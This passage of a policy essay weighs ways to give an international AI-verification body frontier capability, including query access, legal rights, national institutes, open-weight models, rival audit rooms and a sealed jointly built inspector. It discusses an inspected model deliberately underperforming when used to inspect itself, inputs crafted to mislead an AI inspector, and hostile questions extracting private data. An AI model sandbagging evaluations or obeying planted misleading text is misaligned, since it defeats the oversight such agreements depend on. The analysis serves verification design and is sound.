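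More careful inspections can ease the trade-off. In negotiations over intermediate-range missiles in the 1980s, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it couldn't accept them itself. The eventual treaty relied on more limited visits, and inspectors checked missiles leaving a factory with equipment that could identify a banned type without revealing the details of permitted ones.

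An international body can also act as a go-between, seeing everything but telling the other states only whether the inspected party has complied. Coe and Vaynman point out that this works only if both sides believe that the body is impartial and that no rival has penetrated it.

### Better analysis of the same data

Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, argues in *Proving the Negative* (2026) that an AI that finds more violations in a set of data can also infer more secrets from it. Giving a verifier better AI so that it needs less access could therefore backfire. Regular reports that a laboratory's training runs are legal might show how often it experiments, while chip failures might show how reliable a country's computing is. Combined with satellite images, job advertisements and purchases, even a narrow report could help a rival predict when the next model will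 appear. The inspected party also has to consider what a future model might infer from stored data.

Daley expects these fears to reinforce each other. The inspected state restricts its data, so the verifier is less certain. Opponents of the agreement then use that uncertainty to demand more access, and this makes the state more worried about spying. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to verify a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Daley notes that these numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty to accept. The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

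Daley proposes filterability as a remedy, meaning that monitoring should separate evidence of compliance from everything else. The inspected party should also be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed. This extends the argument in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) that states need demonstrable control over what a monitoring tool collects.

For example, a body that recorded the power use of 100 sites every hour as 16-bit numbers would collect about 14 million bits a year. If a device at each site compared the readings with the operator's declaration and sent a weekly yes or no, the body would receive at most 5,200 bits a year. If every answer was yes, it would learn very little beyond the fact that the readings matched the declarations. But a single no could lead to a request for the full readings, so the parties would have to agree in advance on what inspectors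 may see next.

Daley wants technical experts to test how much information such a system leaks when someone asks repeated questions or combines the answers with other data. Researchers have measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but Daley says it is still conjecture that filterability would work against a state. Filterability also can't stop intelligence agencies from drawing conclusions from other sources.

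Filterability is harder to achieve with a frontier model. The parties can build a camera with a fixed resolution and an off switch, but they can't establish everything a general-purpose model might infer from the pictures. Narrow tools are easier to control. For example, a classifier that only labels power readings as training or inference can't write a report on a laboratory's research plans, but it also can't replace a general model in an open-ended search for dangerous abilities.

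Limits on how long the body keeps data would reduce the danger from future models. But they would also stop the body from searching old training code again with better AI, which is one way to make up for starting with weaker AI. A compromise is to leave the data in a store that the inspected party and the body can open only together. The body would keep only hashes of the data, which would reveal any later change. The inspected party could still refuse to open the store, but everyone would see the refusal.

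### What query access leaves unsolved

If the body has only query access, it holds no weights that could be stolen or leaked, and it can't retrain the model for a purpose its members never approved. Someone with a stolen password could still use the model, or collect enough answers to help train a copy by distillation. Limiting the number of queries would make both harder.

If the body borrowed a frontier model, it would still have the power to approve training runs, because that power comes from the treaty. There would also still be a risk of it inferring secrets from inspection data, because it could include that data in its questions to the model. The lender might see those questions, which could reveal what the inspectors suspected and which site they planned to visit next. The lender would then be in a similar position to the American technicians who ran UNSCOM's video system.

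The body could remove names and locations from its questions, but a capable model might work them out from the remaining details. Running a sealed copy of the model on the body's own premises would keep the questions from the lender, but thieves could then try to steal the weights from the body. No single arrangement therefore best protects both the lender's weights and the inspected state's secrets.

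## Ways to supply an international body with frontier capability

An international body that owns no frontier model could still use one that belongs to somebody else. If that works, the fourth premise of the case for frontier AI, that the verifier must control the AI itself, is false. There are several ways to arrange it, and five tests help to compare them:

- Capability: are the AI and the people using it close enough to the frontier for the job?
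- Independence: can the lender or the inspected party influence the result?
- Continuity: can anyone take the AI away?
- Confidentiality: are the inspected party's secrets, the lender's weights and the body's own questions safe?
- Trust by both sides: would the inspected state and its rivals all accept the result?

Some agreements need no international body to verify them. Uppsala University's *Who Watches?* covers 31 arms agreements. In the bilateral ones, the parties check each other in 58 of 61 verification mechanisms. In the multilateral ones, they do so in only 53%, and bodies created by the treaty or borrowed from elsewhere handle the rest. The United States and China could therefore each inspect the other with their own AI. The need to supply an international body with frontier AI arises once states without it join and want a result they can rely on.

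### Query access and the British case

The simplest option is for the body to pay developers to use their models, which gives it the best AI on the market at little cost. When Britain's AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra on its hardest simulated network, the median run cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

A developer could give the body a weaker model than it gives other customers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests mixing an evaluator's queries with ordinary ones as a partial remedy, for example by sending them through an employee's account. But a model that treats the body like any other user will also refuse the dangerous requests evaluators have to make.

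Permission to access frontier models is harder to get than money, as AISI found in the autumn of 2026. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on goodwill. On 1 September, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 without letting AISI test it first. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to the model. AISI was able to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, though, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

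Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. A senior official said Washington wanted to secure American systems before its partners received the models, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg. It was only a request, but earlier in the year the US government had stopped Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard.

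The administration then changed its mind. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* dates the news to 11 October, and the interruption lasted 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the reversal, and he credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country "reliant on someone else's technology" has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He was still very confident that Britain would be able to test the latest models, according to NDTV Profit. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that he also planned to argue for developing more technology at home.

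Both companies launched new models on 22 September, so even a gap of seventeen days can coincide with a release. Having two suppliers didn't protect AISI, because one government could ask both to stop. A body with Chinese members would have less influence in Washington than Britain, a close American ally. If it used models from the companies it inspected as tools, it could lose those tools on the same day as its access to the models it was meant to inspect.

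### A legal right of access

A law can require developers to provide access, so that an evaluator doesn't have to rely on their goodwill. Under Article 92 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate a systemic risk, or to check the developer's compliance when its documents are not enough to establish it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation, and can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, including source code. It can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

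This is a stronger position than AISI's, but it doesn't generally supply a verifier with frontier AI. The Act gives the Commission access to a model to evaluate that model, not to help its experts inspect someone else's. A developer can also keep its best model off the European market. If a foreign government forbids a company to cooperate, the Commission can fine the company but still won't have access to the model.

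A treaty could fill some of these gaps. Each state with frontier developers could guarantee the body a fixed amount of use of those developers' best models, including for inspections in other countries, and promise six months' notice before withdrawing access. By the end of that period, open-weight models might roughly match the model the body was about to lose. The guarantee would still depend on the state keeping its word, but a breach would be obvious to every member.

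### Borrowed staff and national institutes

Developers and governments could also lend people, as states have lent weapons specialists to the nuclear inspectorate. An engineer who has spent a year getting the best out of frontier models can teach the body's staff techniques that aren't written down. That knowledge goes out of date quickly, so the body would have to keep replacing the people it borrowed. They would also need a model to work with, which lending people doesn't provide.

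Both sides may suspect a borrowed expert of working for someone else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions inspectors who live on site with limited communication with their home country, which would slow any leak. But Lawfare points out that people can't inspect a human inspector as thoroughly as code, which they can check down to the last byte.

A network of national institutes could provide staff and access, since each institute deals with the developers in its own country. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, ten other countries have set up organisations like AISI, and several institutes use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. Shared software makes results easier to compare, but a fault in it could affect the results of every institute that uses it.

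The institutes formed an international network in November 2024 and have run several joint tests. In the first, American, British and Singaporean teams tested an open-weight model from Meta. In a larger exercise, network members tested two open-weight models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages and found that the models' safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. In July 2025 the network reported on tests of AI agents, which dealt mainly with method, such as how settings and repeated attempts change results. In these exercises the institutes showed that they can agree on a procedure and follow it, but they did not try to show that a secret frontier model lacks a dangerous ability, which is harder.

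China does not belong to the network. China's closest equivalent, the China AI Safety and Development Association, was founded in 2025 and links existing institutions, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The Shanghai laboratory has tested models for cyberattack skills, biological and chemical knowledge, deception and self-replication, and reported in 2025 that none had crossed its red lines. Chinese regulators require companies to assess public chatbots before launch. The technical standard for these assessments calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, many of them about forbidden content.

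China therefore has researchers who can run capability evaluations and a government that can order Chinese developers to cooperate. Outsiders can't easily judge how skilled these researchers are at elicitation. They have probably had little practice on the most capable American models, since even AISI has had trouble getting early access to those. Beijing would not trust a result from a network without China. No Chinese institute took part when the American and British institutes jointly assessed China's Kimi K3.

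### Outside evaluators in Plan A

The AI Futures Project calls its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 under an agreement that gives independent evaluators a large part. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* lists "total research transparency" among its principles. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, evaluators such as METR now have to justify in advance each piece of information they want to share. If developers had to publish their research, evaluators anywhere could study the newest methods without asking permission, but publication would also help any secret project.

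In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that outside evaluators can make up for an agency's lack of technical knowledge but can't give it legal authority, a way to settle disputes or the power to enforce a decision. Friedman quotes an example from the scenario itself, in which researchers discover how to let models keep learning after release. This would undermine safety cases based on studying a model beforehand. Chinese regulators see no problem, while American regulators and outside risk assessors are alarmed, even though they all have access to the same research.

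Friedman is right about this, but the objection applies equally to a body with its own frontier AI. The power to enter a data centre or delay a release comes from treaties and national laws. States could give that power to a body that hires outside evaluators as easily as to one that trains models. Friedman also argues that monitoring can't give a state a reason to stay in an agreement as the balance of power shifts, and no method of supplying AI can solve that problem. In the scenario's own analysis, the agreement has about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years.

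### Models that need no lender

Once the body has downloaded an open-weight model, nobody can take it back. The body can run the model on its own chips, keep its questions private and train the model for inspection work. But open-weight models are less capable than frontier models, and the AI Security Institute puts the leading ones four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. Developers could also stop publishing new open-weight models. Most of the best ones come from China, so the United States might worry that they have hidden blind spots, but the body could check important findings with models from several countries.

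The body could also use the model it is inspecting, which it wouldn't have to borrow from a third party. Inspectors with access to the model could have it write tests, search for better prompts or look for faults in the test software. The model doing this work would be exactly as capable as the one being tested, and it would never have to leave the developer's premises.

AISI's hardest network, Zero Energy, shows why this could help. It took five months to design, build and secure. A US security company helped to build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped to review its design. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still took control in every completed run, and The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that the network "was solved the first time we used it". A router mistake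 also let a model reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR had tested only in June, failed every time. If AISI had relied on that older model to check the defences, it would have had no sign of how weak they were.

If an international body uses the model it is inspecting as a tool, the developer could have trained that model to do badly when inspecting itself, or the model might deliberately underperform without being trained to. This approach therefore makes it easier to prove a breach but does almost nothing to prove compliance.

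### Rival models in the same room

Rival states could each use their own AI to examine the same evidence, instead of agreeing on one. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a secure audit room inside the data centre, with one computer belonging to the operator and another to the verifier. Both computers receive the files needed to repeat a calculation, including the model's weights. The only lines in and out are optical, so the operator can share sensitive data without letting it leave. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* outlines a similar system, where evidence is also examined in rooms with no outside connection.

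These designs are for checking computation, but the verifier's computer could also run an AI from each state to review code or test the model. Each state would trust the AI it had supplied. If the inspected state's AI reported no breach, the rival state could ignore that report and rely on its own AI. If the rival's AI reported a breach, it would have to supply steps that the inspected state could repeat, so a false accusation would fail.

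The verifying state would send its own model into its rival's data centre, where someone might try to steal a copy. A sealed machine and guards from both states would reduce that risk. An international body could manage the room and compare the models' answers, but it would need at least two members with frontier AI and opposing interests. If both preferred to overlook a violation, the other members might never learn of it.

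### An AI inspector that forgets what it read

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart propose that rival states jointly build an "evaluations bot" to test a state's model in a data centre that both sides trust. The bot would try different attacks as it went and reveal only the result.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) describes the general idea of using a model as a go-between for parties that won't show each other their data. In one example, a regulator wants to know whether a business stores passwords safely, but the business wants to keep its code secret. They agree on a model and fixed instructions. The model reads the code and the database, but can only answer "yes" or "no".

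For an AI agreement, the two proposals could fit together like this:

1. The states agree on a question, the evidence the inspector may read and the answers it may give, such as "breach", "no breach found" and "unable to finish".
2. They train the inspector together or adapt an open-weight model. Each side then plants violations in practice cases to see whether the inspector finds them.
3. They record hashes of the inspector's weights, instructions and software, and seal it in a machine that both sides guard. The machine's chips sign a statement that nothing has changed.
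4. The inspected state loads its encrypted model, code or records, and the machine compares them with hashes that the state supplied earlier.
5. The inspector tries prompts, runs tools and perhaps trains a copy of the model further, without any outside connection.
6. A simple separate program blocks everything except the agreed answers.
7. Both sides watch the machine lose power and have its memory erased.

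The inspected state has to trust that nothing but the answer gets out. A yes or no carries at most one bit of information, but 20 freely chosen yes-or-no questions could pick out one possibility from about a million. The states would therefore have to limit the questions as well as the answers. They also have to trust the erasure. Shumailov and colleagues note that Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips have no mechanism to guarantee it, so operators would have to isolate the machines and switch them off and on.

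For the other states to trust a finding of "no breach", the AI inspector must be capable enough, have no blind spot introduced by its builders, and keep working properly if the evidence contains text designed to mislead it. The last condition is harder to meet because both sides need a copy of the inspector to check it, and the inspected state could use its copy to find inputs that produce the answer it wants. The states could hide some of the inspector's instructions to prevent this, but then the inspected state would be giving its secrets to an AI whose full instructions it hasn't seen.

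Building the inspector together could also expose sensitive information or transfer capabilities. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that rivals could learn about each other's hardware and its weaknesses while developing verification methods. If the inspector had to match the best models, training it jointly would give the weaker state a frontier model. Starting from an open-weight model avoids this transfer but leaves the inspector some months behind the best models.

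The experiments so far are small. Shumailov and colleagues tested whether Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older Google model, could check that no two connected points in a small network had the same colour. It was right 35% of the time and identified only 14% of the correct colourings as correct. It did better at writing a program to do the check, so an inspector should leave exact questions to ordinary software.

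*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a prototype that runs models with 7 to 9 billion weights inside sealed hardware. In one application, hostile questions made two of the three unprotected models reveal private details every time. Extra training and a second model that screened the answers cut the rate to between 1% and 3%. Even at 1%, 300 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of extracting something, so there is good reason to allow only fixed answers. The signed records added less than 0.2% to the running time. But the prototype relies on the chip's maker being honest, and it doesn't deal with attacks that read secrets from a chip's timing or power use.

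Lawfare describes a demonstration by AISI, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from several organisations. The demonstration tested the sealed exchange but not an AI inspector's judgement. No one seems to have publicly tested an AI inspector on a frontier model while a state tried to deceive the inspector. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that AI could do this kind of confidential work within one to four years, and warned that models capable enough for a task might not be trustworthy.

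### Comparing the options

The fourth premise is too strong, because a verifier can act on a borrowed AI's findings whenever people or ordinary programs can confirm them. The premise holds better when the AI finds nothing, because a verifier can't rely on that result if the AI's supplier wants the inspection to find nothing. But the verifier can avoid this problem without owning a frontier model. It could use open-weight models on its own chips for routine work, and secure treaty rights to models from at least two rival states for the hardest cases. The ratings below are rough judgements and assume that each option is used alone.

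| Option | Capability | Independence | Continuity | Confidentiality | Trust by both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query access | High | Low | Low | Low, because the lender may see the questions | Low if the lender is a rival |
| Legal right of access | High for the models it covers | Medium | Medium, if governments obey the law | Medium | Depends on who appoints the experts |
| Seconded staff | High skill, but no model | Medium | Medium | Low, because people remember | Medium with mixed teams |
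| Network of national institutes | Varies by member | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low while China is outside |
| Open-weight models on the body's chips | Some months behind | High | High for models already downloaded | High | Medium, because of possible blind spots |
| Rival models in parallel | High | High if the states' interests differ | Medium | Medium | High for findings that both can repeat |
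| Inspected model as a tool | Equal to the inspected model | Low | High while inspectors have access | High | High for confirmed breaches, low for clean results |
| Jointly built AI inspector | Uncertain | High if no side can tamper with it | High once built, but it needs updating | High in principle | Potentially high, but untested |
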